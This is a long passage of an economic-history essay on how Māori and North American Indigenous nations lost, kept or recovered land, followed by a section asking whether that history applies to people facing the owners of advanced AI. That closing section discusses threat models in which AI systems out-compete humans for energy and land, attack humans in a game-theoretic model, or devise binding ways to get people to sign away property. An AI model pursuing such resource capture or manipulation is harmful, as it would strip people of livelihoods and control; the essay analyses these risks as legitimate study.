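As in the United States, though, preventing fraud did not require a single buyer, and the Crown had a financial reason to exclude other buyers. By 1844 it had spent a little over £4,000 on Māori land and received more than £40,000 from land sales. A Māori man named Paora complained that the government bought land cheaply and sold it at a high price, and that his people did not know what happened to the money.

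### What the Crown and private buyers paid

Parliament ended the monopoly in the 1860s, but the government later resumed buying land, with special powers. Banner's figures allow a rough comparison of the prices, at 240 pence to the pound.

| Buyer and period | Acres | Pence per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Crown, mainly the South Island, 1846–53 | 32.6 million | Under 0.5 |
| Crown, Auckland area, before 1865 | 1.6 million | 13 |
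| Crown, Hawke's Bay, 1851–62 | 1.5 million | 6 |
| Private buyers, Hawke's Bay, 1865–73 | 145,000 | 167 |
| Crown, nationwide, 1871–84 | Not given | Just over 36 |
| Crown, nationwide, 1890s | 2.3 million | 48 |

In Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, private buyers paid about 26 times as much per acre as the Crown had paid earlier. Competition cannot explain all of this increase. Private buyers bought less than a tenth as much land as the Crown had and may have chosen the best land, and land values had probably risen as settlers arrived.

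Comparing prices from the same years is more useful. From 1871 to 1884, the Crown paid 53 percent of what private buyers paid. The land still varied in quality, but the gap suggests that having only one buyer roughly halved the price. The full effect may have been larger, because the government was also selling settlers cheap land from its earlier purchases, which kept down the prices private buyers offered Māori.

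### Refusing to sell together

In the 1850s many North Island tribes agreed to stop selling land. They chose a king and placed their land under his authority, which gave him the right to forbid sales. By 1860 sales had almost stopped.

Agreements not to sell land usually collapse because the first member to break one can charge a high price. Banner argues that the Crown's monopoly removed this temptation, because the only lawful buyer would keep paying the same low price even when land became scarce. Tribal decisions also required broad consent, so a minority could block a sale.

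In 1861 Governor Gore Browne told a Māori assembly that it was illegal to band together to stop others from dealing with their own property as they wished, although his government had prohibited Māori from selling land to anyone but the government.

After more than twenty years of Crown monopoly, Māori still owned most of the North Island. They had little power over the price of their land, but could refuse to sell it.

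### How the Native Land Court worked

The Native Lands Act of 1862 recognized Māori customary rights and allowed private buyers to purchase land once its owners had formal titles. It provided for a court of local chiefs chaired by a European, but war prevented the act from taking full effect, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's *He Kura Whenua ka Rokohanga*. A second act in 1865 created a more formal Native Land Court, where Māori assessors sat with the judges.

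Any Māori person could ask the Court to decide who owned a block of land, even if everyone else in the community objected. The others then had to take part or risk losing their rights. Judges considered only the evidence presented in the courtroom and usually refused to reopen a case for people who had missed it. One man learned from the official gazette that the Court, sitting in another town, was hearing a claim to his land, and he arrived by canoe just in time to save it.

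The 1865 act allowed no more than ten owners for blocks under 5,000 acres. Larger blocks could go to a tribe, but the Court generally named ten people or fewer for these too. Many Māori expected the named owners to act as trustees for everyone else, but the law treated them as the only owners. In Hawke's Bay, 250 people received 569,000 acres that had belonged to nearly 4,000. Some sold or mortgaged the land to pay debts, including debts they had taken on for their communities.

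Parliament tried to correct this in 1867 by letting the Court register the other owners too. Chief Judge Francis Fenton treated the change as optional. By 1870 only 84 of the Court's 1,769 certificates noted that a block had more than ten owners.

An 1873 act required the Court to list every owner but created no body through which they could manage the land together. Each owner had an undivided share, much like an heir to an American allotment. Unlike those heirs, the owners could often sell their shares to outsiders.

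Banner explains how one owner could put pressure on the rest to sell. Suppose 500 people own a block, and none would sell a share for less than £10 as long as they all follow customary rules about using it. One indebted owner leases a share to a settler, which under English law lets the settler graze cattle on the whole block. Each remaining share is now worth only £2 to its owner, so when the settler offers £3 a share, they all gain by accepting. The settler can buy the other 499 shares for £1,497, although their owners would previously have refused anything below £4,990.

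Later laws required more owners to consent before a sale or lease took effect. Banner thinks this made little difference, because a settler could put cattle on the land and collect the signatures afterwards.

### Fees, surveys and debts

Going to court was expensive even for people who did not want to sell. Each side paid £1 for every day of its case and usually hired a lawyer. Claimants also needed a survey, which in forest meant cutting boundary lines four feet wide. If they could not pay the surveyor, the debt became a charge on the land.

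The Court often sat for months in settler towns without announcing when it would hear each case. Families had to pay for food and lodging while they waited, sometimes through a planting or harvest season. A land buyer recalled that Māori sold land for £13,000 during a three-month sitting at Hokianga, in the far north, and went home with none of the money.

Māori sellers could not easily recover these costs by charging more, because settlers could buy government land instead. In 1882 the Crown still owned about 24 million usable acres, many of which it had bought cheaply under its monopoly.

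Some Māori landowners were in debt before their cases reached court. In 1873 a commission found that in nearly all the Hawke's Bay sales it investigated, Māori had sold land to pay existing debts. From the early 1870s, government buyers in some districts also let Māori landowners take goods from shops on credit, then took over the debts and collected payment in land.

By then the government could announce that it was negotiating for a block and bar private buyers. An owner who owed the government money could not then pay the debt by selling to someone else at a better price. In 1877 Parliament extended this power to purchases for any purpose, and it made the Crown the only lawful buyer again from 1886 to 1888 and from 1894 to 1909. The market had been fully open to private buyers for only about six years, from 1865 to 1871.

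### What the Waitangi Tribunal found

The Waitangi Tribunal investigates Māori claims that the Crown broke the 1840 treaty. Its inquiries found that the Crown, in its "predatory" purchasing, bypassed tribal leaders and bought shares from individuals for very little. They also found that the Crown often used its legal powers to shut out competitors and impose its own prices.

In a report on Northland, the Waitangi Tribunal (2024) called the new system of land titles "particularly devastating". By 1900, Māori owned only a third of the district, and many no longer had enough land to live on. The Waitangi Tribunal (2025) restated its finding that the Crown's treaty breaches had caused severe and lasting harm in the district. It had also found that Northland's chiefs did not give up their sovereignty in 1840. If so, the chiefs never agreed to the sovereignty that the Crown later used to redesign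 their property system.

Historians disagree about whether officials created individual titles to transfer land to settlers. Fenton openly wanted to end communal ownership, but some supporters may have believed that secure titles would help Māori borrow money and develop their land. The Tribunal notes that the effects were clear within ten years, and the government kept buying land. The historian Angela Ballara suggests that the government could have kept its treaty promises by colonizing more slowly and leasing more land instead of buying it.

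### The number of buyers and the right to refuse

Māori owned more than 60 million acres in 1800 but only 7 million by 1911. Between 1865 and 1899, settlers and the government bought about 11 million acres in the North Island in sales involving the Native Land Court. The Crown also confiscated a few million acres after the wars of the 1860s, so individual titles were not the only cause of the loss.

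Compared with the purchases of 1846 to 1853, the sales after 1865 took land from many more people, including communities that had refused to sell while the Crown was the only buyer. Fewer acres changed hands after 1865, but the earlier purchases were mostly in the thinly populated South Island, so the lower acreage does not show that the open market slowed the loss.

New Zealand and Hawaii tried several combinations of buyers and sellers:

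| Who could decide to sell | One lawful buyer | Competing private buyers |
|---|---|---|
| The community | New Zealand for most of 1840–65 | New Zealand, briefly from 1844 |
| Individual owners | New Zealand, 1894–1909 | New Zealand, 1865–71; Hawaii after 1850 |

More buyers tended to raise the price of land, while individual titles made it harder for a community to keep its land. In Hawaii, a chief could sell an estate without the consent of the commoners who lived there. In New Zealand, one owner in debt could bring a whole community's land before the Court.

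The most promising arrangement for Māori was probably one in which private buyers competed for land while tribes still decided together whether to sell. Governor Robert FitzRoy allowed this in 1844. He first charged private buyers a fee of 10 shillings an acre, which deterred most of them. In October he cut the fee to a penny an acre, and many purchases followed. The British government recalled him, and by 1846 the legislature had made private purchases a crime. The experiment was too short to show how much land Māori would have kept, but with higher prices they could have raised the same money by selling less land.

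## Where Indigenous nations kept or recovered land

Some Indigenous communities in the United States and Canada kept land, bought it back, or won payment for it much later. Their histories help show which protections worked, although in several cases the protections may have worked mainly because few settlers wanted the land.

### The communities that stayed in Michigan

After the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the federal government tried to move Michigan's Indigenous people west of the Mississippi. Only about 8 percent went, or 651 of roughly 7,600 to 8,300 people.

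Indigenous nations that kept land often did so because settlers placed little value on it. Central Michigan University's *The Potawatomi Experience of Federal Removal Policy* notes that Ojibwe and Odawa land at first interested few settlers, so officials concentrated on removing the Potawatomi. This fits the finding by Carlos and colleagues that cessions became more likely once even a few settlers lived nearby.

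The Odawa and Ojibwe still took the threat of removal seriously. According to the National Park Service's *Leaving Our Native Country Forever*, Michigan's nations gave up millions of acres by treaty so they could stay. When the Senate approved an 1836 treaty with the Odawa and Ojibwe, it limited their reservations to five years. Some communities then saved annuity money and bought plots from the government, as settlers did.

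The Potawatomi are a better test because settlers wanted their land. Central Michigan University's *Removal* notes that one group, the Pokagon Potawatomi, negotiated a treaty right in 1833 to remain in Michigan. A government document, *Indians in Michigan and Indiana*, describes Potawatomi who used treaty cash to buy government land near the reserves they had just ceded. They then received no annuities for about six years. When they complained, the commissioner of Indian affairs sent them $1,587.50 for 1843, their estimated share under one treaty, although they were entitled to a share of all earlier annuities. Owning land probably made it easier for them to wait for the money.

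The federal government sent other Potawatomi in southwestern Michigan west in the summer of 1840, after a two-year delay because it was short of money following the depression of 1837, according to the Nottawaseppi Huron Band of the Potawatomi's *1840 Forced Relocation*. They lived in the same part of the state as the Pokagon Potawatomi, so land value doesn't explain the difference well. The treaty right and the land purchases explain it better. But the Pokagon Potawatomi were also Catholic, which may have won them allies.

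In Ohio, the Ottawa (also called Odawa) had lost so much land by the 1820s that many relied on credit from traders to live. The Ottawa Tribe of Oklahoma's *Removal From Ohio* describes villages that disagreed sharply about removal and negotiated separately with the government. They resisted, but the government expelled all the villages along the Maumee River in the 1830s.

Buying land did not always protect it. At Burt Lake, in northern Michigan, an Odawa and Ojibwe community bought land and placed it in trust with the state's governor. Local officials taxed it anyway, a timber dealer acquired it for the unpaid taxes, and in 1900 he and the sheriff burned the village. *Morality vs. Legality* (2007) argues that this resulted from confusion over treaties, trusts and tax laws rather than from a crime. Even if that is right, the community lost land it had paid for because other people decided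 how the law applied.

### The Meskwaki purchase in Iowa

In the 1840s the United States moved the Meskwaki, also called the Fox, from Iowa to Kansas with their Sauk allies. Some Meskwaki hid in Iowa or soon came back, according to the Newberry Library. In 1856 Iowa's legislature agreed to let those in Tama County stay. In the act, quoted in *Meskwaki Timeline*, it also asked the governor to press federal officials to pay them their annuities.

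The Meskwaki chief, Mamenwaneke, came to Iowa with $735 collected from Meskwaki families. Iowa PBS's *Mesquakies Return to Iowa* credits Governor James Grimes and sympathetic settlers with helping the Meskwaki buy 80 acres in July 1857. The price was $1,000, according to Encyclopedia Dubuque, so the rest of the money must have come from elsewhere. They paid $12.50 an acre, ten times the minimum price of public land.

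Low land value therefore cannot explain this purchase. Its small size might, since other Iowans gave up very little by letting the Meskwaki buy 80 acres at a good price. The Meskwaki also needed a state government willing to have them as residents.

The State Historical Society of Iowa's *Deed of Land Sale to Meskwaki, July 13, 1857* shows that the governor and his successors held the title in trust for five named Meskwaki and their heirs. The trust would have made it hard for one person in debt to sell the land. The settlement was not a reservation, and the government never divided it into allotments.

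Federal officials did not pay annuities to the Meskwaki in Iowa until 1867. That January, the Meskwaki travelled 130 miles to get the money and then bought another 40 acres, according to the State Historical Society of Iowa's *Meskwaki Land Purchases* (2004). The Meskwaki Nation now owns more than 8,100 acres, a hundred times the original purchase but less than a quarter of 1 percent of the land taken by the Sac and Fox treaty of 1804 alone.

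### The Navajo return and Red Lake's common land

In the winter of 1863–64, the US Army destroyed Navajo crops and livestock, then marched thousands of people to Bosque Redondo, in eastern New Mexico. Crops failed there, and the government had to feed the Navajos at great expense. In 1868 General William T. Sherman suggested moving them to Indian Territory, but their leader Barboncito refused to go anywhere except home. The treaty they signed that June gave them a reservation of about 3.4 million acres in their homeland, along with 15,000 sheep and goats.

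The Navajos had recovered only part of their land, but the animals helped them live without rations. They were united in demanding to go home, though they had little military power and no court to enforce the demand. The government's costs probably mattered more than their unity. If the Sioux had refused to sell their land in 1876, the government would have saved money by ending their rations, whereas it could save money on the Navajos by letting them go home.

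Settlers also had little interest in such dry land. The Navajos' refusal to go to Indian Territory probably influenced Sherman's decision to give up on sending them there. Cost and land value don't fully explain that decision, since the Navajos might also have learned to feed themselves in Indian Territory.

Land value explains later events less well. The government enlarged the Navajo reservation several times starting in 1878, and the Navajos kept it after companies found oil there in the 1920s.

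Ojibwe leaders at Red Lake, in northern Minnesota, refused allotment, the division of shared land into individual plots. An 1889 law called for officials to buy much of the Ojibwe land in the state and allot most of the rest. Red Lake's leaders gave up about 2.9 million acres but insisted on keeping the remainder in common. They sold more land in 1904 and still refused to divide what was left.

Officials did divide White Earth, another Ojibwe reservation in Minnesota. Congress lifted many of the restrictions on selling plots there in 1906, and outsiders soon acquired most of the land. White Earth had better farmland, so buyers may have tried harder to get it. But lumber companies wanted Red Lake's pine, so common ownership at least partly explains why Red Lake kept its land. It also helped that Congress did not force Red Lake to divide its land, as the 1903 *Lone Wolf* decision would have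 allowed.

### Restoule and the four-dollar annuity

The Anishinaabe, a group of peoples that includes the Ojibwe and Odawa, ceded the northern shores of Lake Huron and Lake Superior in 1850. They did not recover the land, but they had negotiated a claim to some of the wealth it produced. The Supreme Court of Canada recounts this history in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024).

In the 1840s the Crown (the Canadian term for the government in its legal role) began licensing mines on land it had not bought. In 1849 two chiefs, Shingwaukonse and Nebenaigoching, led about 100 people in a protest at a mine. The next year William Robinson, a government negotiator, made two treaties covering more than 100,000 square kilometres.

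Other treaties of the period paid about $10 per person a year. Robinson had less money to offer, and a government commission had called the land "vast but sterile". He offered about $1.60 to $1.70 per person, and more if the land turned out to be valuable. Shingwaukonse repeatedly asked for $10. Robinson refused, and warned that chiefs who did not sign would get nothing for their people.

The Crown promised, in what lawyers call the augmentation clause, to increase the annuity "from time to time" if the land produced enough for it to do so "without incurring loss". Each person's payment could not exceed £1, then about $4, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order". The Anishinaabe probably got this clause partly because the land was expected to produce little, so the promise seemed likely to cost the Crown little.

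The Crown raised the annuity to $4 in 1875 and never raised it again, despite earning money from mining, forestry and other uses of the land. According to evidence from 2017, 43,472 people were entitled to the annuity. Paying them $4 each would cost about $174,000 a year.

The Lake Superior Anishinaabe sued in 2001 and the Lake Huron Anishinaabe in 2014. One of the main questions was whether the annuity was limited to $4. The trial judge thought that $4 limited only what each person received and that the total annuity had no cap. The Supreme Court held instead that the Crown had to raise the annuity to $4 once it could afford to, but had discretion over anything more.

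However, the Court ruled that the Crown had to consider further increases from time to time and decide on them honourably, and that courts could review its decisions. The Crown had broken the treaties by not considering an increase since 1875. In a passage quoted by the legal blog ABlawg (2024), the Court called the Crown a "patently unreliable and untrustworthy treaty partner". The claims were not too late, because Ontario's time limits for lawsuits did not apply to them.

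The Lake Huron Anishinaabe had already settled their past claims for $10 billion, half from Canada and half from Ontario. The Court gave the Crown six months to reach a settlement with the Lake Superior Anishinaabe or set an amount itself. The two governments offered $3 billion in total, the Anishinaabe asked for $35.7 billion, and in January 2025 the Crown set the amount at $3.6 billion.

The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026) left that amount in place. Canada and Ontario had justified it in very different ways:

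| | Canada's calculation | Ontario's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue from the land, with interest | $11.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Share for the Anishinaabe | 27%, or $3 billion | 100%, or $2.7 billion |
| Additions | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |

The judge called the matching totals an "unexplained coincidence". Both governments had compared their results with the Lake Huron settlement, so they may have chosen the total first and the shares afterwards. The interest rate mattered even more. The Anishinaabe's own estimate of net revenue is about $11.2 billion with interest at 5.3 percent, but $56.9 billion at 7.2 percent.

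Even a weakly enforced augmentation clause was better than a fixed payment. The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation in Alberta still receives $5 per person a year under an 1899 treaty. In July 2026 it sued, arguing that its ancestors had expected the benefits to keep their value (Jack Farrell, 2026, *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*). Its treaty has no augmentation clause to support that argument.

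So far, the Anishinaabe have found it easier to win compensation for the past than a higher annuity. In September 2025, Canada was still paying the $4 annuity while it worked out how to update the amount, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Enforcing the treaty was also expensive. The Robinson Huron Treaty Litigation Fund (2026) reports that it paid its lawyers $510 million in fees, which a court reduced to $23 million.

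### Cowichan Tribes and private land

In most of British Columbia, Indigenous nations never ceded their land by treaty. In August 2025 the province's Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled that the Cowichan Nation still held Aboriginal title to land in Richmond, near Vancouver. Aboriginal title, Canada's counterpart to Indian title, is a nation's collective right to use and control its land. Since 1982, governments have had to justify infringing it.

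The Cowichan claimed about 1,846 acres, including the site of a summer village, according to JFK Law's *Landmark Decision in Cowichan Tribes Case*. The encyclopedia article *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada* reports that they won title to about 732 acres, as well as a right to fish in the Fraser River.

Some of that land belonged to private owners in fee simple. No Canadian court had declared Aboriginal title over such land before, according to the law firm BLG (2026). The judge declared the titles held by Canada and the city of Richmond "defective and invalid" but suspended this declaration for 18 months, until February 2027.

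As Powless (2026) points out in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*, the Cowichan had not asked the court to cancel private titles. But the judge found that the Crown had unjustifiably infringed Cowichan title by granting those private titles, and told the province to negotiate over the conflict. The ruling therefore left private owners with their titles but did not settle how these would coexist with Cowichan title.

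Canada appealed four of the court's six findings in September 2025, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada. British Columbia also decided to appeal and to seek a pause in carrying out the ruling, as Voice Online's *Province to appeal Cowichan Tribes court decision* reports. In June 2026, while the appeals were unresolved, the trial judge refused to reopen the case for Montrose Properties, the area's largest landowner.

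In another case, New Brunswick's highest court reached the opposite conclusion, that courts cannot declare Aboriginal title over private land. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal in May 2026 without giving reasons, so it has not settled the disagreement. *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal of First Nation’s Nootka Island* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the court has agreed to hear the Nuchatlaht First Nation's claim to about 200 square kilometres of Nootka Island. That case may clarify what a nation must prove to win title.

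The Cowichan won because they had never ceded the land, a court was willing to enforce their title, and they could sustain a very long case. *Case Comment* (Hickling, 2026) counts 513 days of evidence and argument and 86 lawyers. Low land value cannot explain the victory, since the area includes distribution centres for Canadian Tire and Coca-Cola, according to The Canadian Press. Until the appeals end, it is uncertain how much land the Cowichan will recover.

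### What the cases have in common

All these communities were organized enough to keep pressing a collective demand. But so were the Cherokees, who lost their land in the East despite a favourable court ruling.

Cash helped the Potawatomi and the Meskwaki because they could buy land that the government had already opened to settlers. They no longer had to bargain with a single buyer, but at settlers' prices they could afford only small tracts. Courts helped mainly in the recent Canadian cases, where governments accepted that they had to obey rulings or appeal them.

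In northern Michigan and on the original Navajo reservation, the best competing explanation is that few others wanted the land. This explains less about Red Lake and very little about Iowa or Richmond.

Six cases are too few to show how much each protection mattered, especially since they were chosen because the communities kept or recovered land. A fair test would start with every nation that had savings, unity or a strong legal claim in, say, 1830, and count how many still had their land a century later. Most nations did far worse than these six, and many have no recognized land.

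## Does the history apply to people facing the owners of advanced AI?

An Econlib article from May 2026 uses an example from nineteenth-century Lancashire to explain why people may keep working even when AI systems outperform them. A master weaver could wind bobbins faster than any apprentice, but left the winding to apprentices because he lost too much cloth for every hour he spent away from the loom. Similarly, computing power is scarce, so its owners will use it where it earns most and pay people to do other things. Some people go further and conclude that comparative advantage will always leave everyone with something to sell.

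Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that Europeans could profit more from Native Americans' land than from trading with them. Ricardo's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that each party can choose to be left alone. Indigenous nations traded extensively with settlers, as the fur and deerskin trades show, and still lost their land. People who repeat the reply sometimes add that settlers hardly traded with these nations, but that claim is false and weakens the reply.

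The answer also depends on whether the stronger party would be AI systems that hold property and pursue their own goals, or human owners who use AI in their dealings with everyone else. The case of human owners is closer to the history and to how AI works today. In either case, the record of land loss is evidence about people. Claims about a fully automated economy are conjecture, even when they come from a formal model, because nobody has observed such an economy.

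### AI systems acting for themselves

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to ask when humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would fight. In their hypothetical example, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if they ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

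"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In its model, each small trade would then be worth 3 units to each side, and the two sides could keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each would have earned more than it could by attacking.

This calculation gives a distant trade the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally require more trades, but beyond some level of impatience, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth less than the one before by a small rate r, an endless series is worth about 3 ÷ r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, a side could discount the future by up to about 24 percent a year and still prefer to trade. With one trade a month, the limit is about 0.7 percent a year.

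Peace might also leave people with very little. In another of their examples, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources, and humans and AI systems are equally likely to win, so each side expects 40 percent. If the AI systems' chance of winning rises to 95 percent, they expect 76 percent from a war and humans expect 4, so a peaceful settlement could leave humans with anything from 4 to 24 percent. Similarly, in Anderson and McChesney's model of raiding and trading, the two sides can still agree on a sale after the price has collapsed.

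Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail against AI systems that could win a conflict while losing almost nothing, or that had nothing to gain from trade. It would also do little about human owners, who already have all the rights it would grant.

### Chips, energy and the cost of living

The Hudson's Bay Company had to pay hunters for furs because its own employees did not trap. Farmers moving into the Ohio country wanted the land itself. Whether the owners of AI would resemble the company or the farmers depends largely on what they are short of.

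Salib and Goldstein compare a shortage of computer chips with a shortage of energy. People do not need AI chips to live, so if chips are scarce, it makes sense to save them for the most valuable work and hire people for the rest. But people do need energy, so if it is scarce and a machine uses less of it than a worker does for the same work, keeping the worker alive takes energy that the machine could use more productively.

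A simple model shows what this could do to wages. Employers will not pay a person more for a day's work than it would cost to have a machine do it. Let c be the cost of the chips for that work, p the price of a unit of energy, a the units the machine uses, and h the units a person needs to live for a day, including the energy that goes into food. Then:

Highest wage = c + pa

Cost of living = ph

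The wage covers the cost of living only if c is at least p(h − a). In the table, the machine needs 1 unit of energy, the person needs 3, and all the prices are invented.

| | Chips for a day's work | Unit of energy | Highest wage | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| Chips become scarce | $190 | $10 | $200 | $30 |
| Energy becomes scarce | $50 | $150 | $200 | $450 |
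| Only chips become cheap | $4 | $10 | $14 | $30 |
| Chips and energy become cheap | $4 | $1 | $5 | $3 |

In every row, a person could find work at some wage, but in the third and fourth rows that wage would be too low to live on. Comparative advantage can therefore hold even when people cannot support themselves by working. The second and third rows have the same highest wage, so a rise in wages alone would not show whether people were better off.

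Econlib's article concedes that wages may fall towards the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, but expects physical limits to keep computing scarce. It puts the limit at chips about 140 times denser than today's, when their parts would be the width of an atom. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, so shrinking parts that much in both length and width would fit about 20,000 times as many into the same area.

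The article's argument also depends on shortages of land and electricity keeping computing expensive. But people need land and electricity too, so these shortages could raise the cost of living faster than wages, as in the third row.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. The economic reasoning is sound, but the paper does not estimate how likely this is. Salib and Goldstein point out that very capable AI might instead help build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage, which would move the economy towards the last row.

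One reason for optimism is that owners of AI would have less incentive than settlers did to drive people from their homes. Settlers often wanted the same fertile valleys that Indigenous nations farmed, while a data centre can stand on land that few people want. Owners of AI could still bid up the price of energy.

### Living without a wage

In 1750 a Cree hunter could refuse to trade and still eat. Most people today buy their food with wages, so they would need savings, relatives or government support if employers stopped hiring them. In this respect they have less to fall back on than many Indigenous nations had when the land losses began.

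Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US national output stayed around 60 percent for over a century. Most of the rest goes to owners of land, buildings and businesses. Ownership of these is much more concentrated than employment, so a shift from wages to profits would leave many households with little.

Economists disagree about how far the shift could go. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model of growth if automation goes far enough. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) explain that this has not happened so far because workers and tools have needed each other, so a growing stock of tools made workers more valuable. If machines could run without workers, this would no longer be true.

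The essay *agi will not make labor worthless* answers that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and can specialize in what they do differently. History gives this some support. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, they shrank as a share of the economy, while services that still needed people grew. Salib and Goldstein think the same shift could keep human work valuable even after AI surpasses people at every task. But past machines always left some tasks that only people could do, so this history is weak evidence about AI that can do every task.

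Even if labour's share of income collapsed, workers might still become richer. If an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 3 percent, workers' total income rises from 60 to 300. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people prosper but control a shrinking share of the economy. They see something similar in Indigenous cultures in North America today, which use modern tools to make more elaborate art and reach more people but remain marginal within modern states.

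People without jobs in the AI economy could also work for each other. A baker and a plumber can trade bread for repairs whether or not any AI company wants to hire them. Salib and Goldstein expect such an economy to survive where AI is too expensive for ordinary tasks. But the baker needs premises, flour and fuel. If these become too expensive, the baker is in the same position as the hunter who could no longer gather materials for a cooking vessel.

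### Votes and citizenship

In a democracy where AI threatened most people's livelihoods, the people at risk could outvote the owners of AI, which is probably the most important difference from the history. They could tax the owners, regulate them or take a share of their companies. Few members of Indigenous nations could vote for the Congress that decided how to acquire their land. Settlers could, and they used their growing political power to obtain cheap land and military protection.

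Citizens would have less political influence if governments stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have listened to ordinary people partly because they rely on them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can become less responsive to their people. Rentier states are evidence for the argument, though Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. It is conjecture that AI revenue would have the same effect and that automated police and armies would make protest useless.

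Redistribution could also give governments more power over the people who receive it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens living on state support would lose influence over the state just as it gained economic leverage over them. Congress used this kind of leverage when it threatened to stop feeding the Sioux. But unlike people living on state support today, the Sioux could not vote out the members of Congress who made the threat.

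Votes are less useful to a minority. Māori men elected four members of New Zealand's Parliament from 1868, but Māori continued to lose land for decades. Votes are also less useful when the owners are abroad, because people in a country without major AI companies cannot vote for the government that taxes those companies. They have governments of their own, but the Cherokees also had a government and still lost their land.

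### When both sides rely on the same property law

Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people's property could be safe even if their labour became worthless. The other 49 American states could amend the Constitution and seize everything in Alaska, which Assadi values at about $1 trillion. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. Assadi therefore wants AI systems to own property too, so that they would have something to lose if property rights collapsed.

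American law made this kind of restraint less likely. Settlers held titles granted by the government, while Indigenous nations had only a right of occupancy, so taking the nations' land did not put settlers' farms at legal risk.

A homeowner and a shareholder in an AI company today rely on the same courts and much the same law, so an attack on one's property rights could endanger the other's. Hawaii offers some evidence that sharing a legal system helps protect owners. After the United States annexed the islands, it respected the chiefs' private titles but took the royal estate, which looked like public land.

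Assadi's reading of American history is less convincing. Assadi argues that Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees was irrational because it taught other nations not to trust the United States. Removal cost the country as a whole a great deal, but other people largely paid for the land that Georgians won in the lottery, so the policy could be bad for the United States and still attractive to those who wanted the land. The government also later acquired most of the remaining land, whether or not the nations trusted it.

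Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging the nations to farm more intensively and then buying the land they no longer needed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi describes this as a "semi-coerced sale" that might have left the nations about 10 percent of their land. Assadi calls the policy economically rational but does not claim it was just. If this is the favourable precedent, people could lose most of what they own and still hold secure titles to the rest.

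The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also questioned whether taking property from people would frighten AI systems, since they could distinguish between those who still did useful work and those who did not. Assadi replied that older AI systems would expect to become obsolete themselves, so they would not want to set that precedent. The more pessimistic essay *on owning galaxies* suggests that AI systems might respect each other's property under rules that left humans out, much as European powers agreed among themselves who could buy Indigenous land.

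Human owners of AI would find it harder to exclude other humans so openly, but they could seek narrower exceptions. Congress promised the Pacific railway companies that it would end Indian title along their route, but it left ordinary property law intact. A government could similarly make it easier to force the sale of land for power lines or data centres. Landowners would normally receive compensation, so this would be much less harmful than confiscation, but they would lose the right to refuse a sale.

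### More buyers do not help people with nothing to sell

Several companies now sell advanced AI, and no law makes one of them the only lawful buyer of labour or land. This is an advantage over the nations' position. Competition between buyers had helped both hunters on Hudson Bay and Māori landowners get better prices.

But competition raises the price only of things that buyers want. Indigenous nations owned land, so they would have gained if settlers had bid against each other for it. A tenant today owns no land and would face higher rent if AI companies and other buyers bid for the same site. The tenant might benefit from competition among companies selling AI services, but not necessarily by enough to offset the higher rent.

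Competition can also disappear for reasons outside the weaker party's control. The Choctaws lost much of their bargaining power after Spain and the United States agreed on their border. AI companies might merge, or one might pull far ahead of the rest.

### Disease, numbers and speed

Epidemics killed many of the people who could have defended Indigenous land. Ordinary economic competition from AI would not cause similar deaths, so people would probably lose their power to resist more slowly than Indigenous nations did. An AI-assisted biological attack could be just as deadly, but it would be a separate danger.

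Settlers also gained power through numbers, and here AI might have a greater advantage. Companies can copy a trained system wherever they have the chips and energy to run it. Salib and Goldstein warn that AI systems with a right to copy themselves could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude. Unlike settlers, copies that companies own would not vote or need farms, so they would be more likely to displace people from their jobs than from their homes.

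On the Canadian Plains, nations that suddenly lost their bison were more likely to sign treaties than those that lost them gradually. This suggests that people cope better when they have time to find another way to live, though losing a job to AI is not the same as losing a food supply.

Assadi expects AI to join the economy gradually, and estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI will rapidly improve its own software. Assadi bases this partly on the fact that AI systems in January 2026 still struggled with tasks such as booking flights. Weaknesses like this can disappear within months, so they are poor evidence that people will have decades to adapt.

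Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, which energy shortages, for instance, could halt. The history supports the narrower claim that a series of small losses can add up to a very large one, but it cannot show that AI will keep improving.

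### Losing property lawfully

Many Indigenous landowners lost their property without a battle. Under allotment, some sold their land to pay taxes or debts, and these were recorded as ordinary sales. People who lost their wages to AI could likewise be forced to sell their homes to pay bills, even if courts upheld their titles.

*On owning galaxies* argues that a far more capable AI could find a legally binding way to get people to sign away their property. This is conjecture, but it has a precedent. In 1851, Dakota leaders signed the traders' paper although nobody had read it aloud or translated it. People today might use their own AI systems to check a contract, but that would help only if they could trust those systems and the other side's were not much better.

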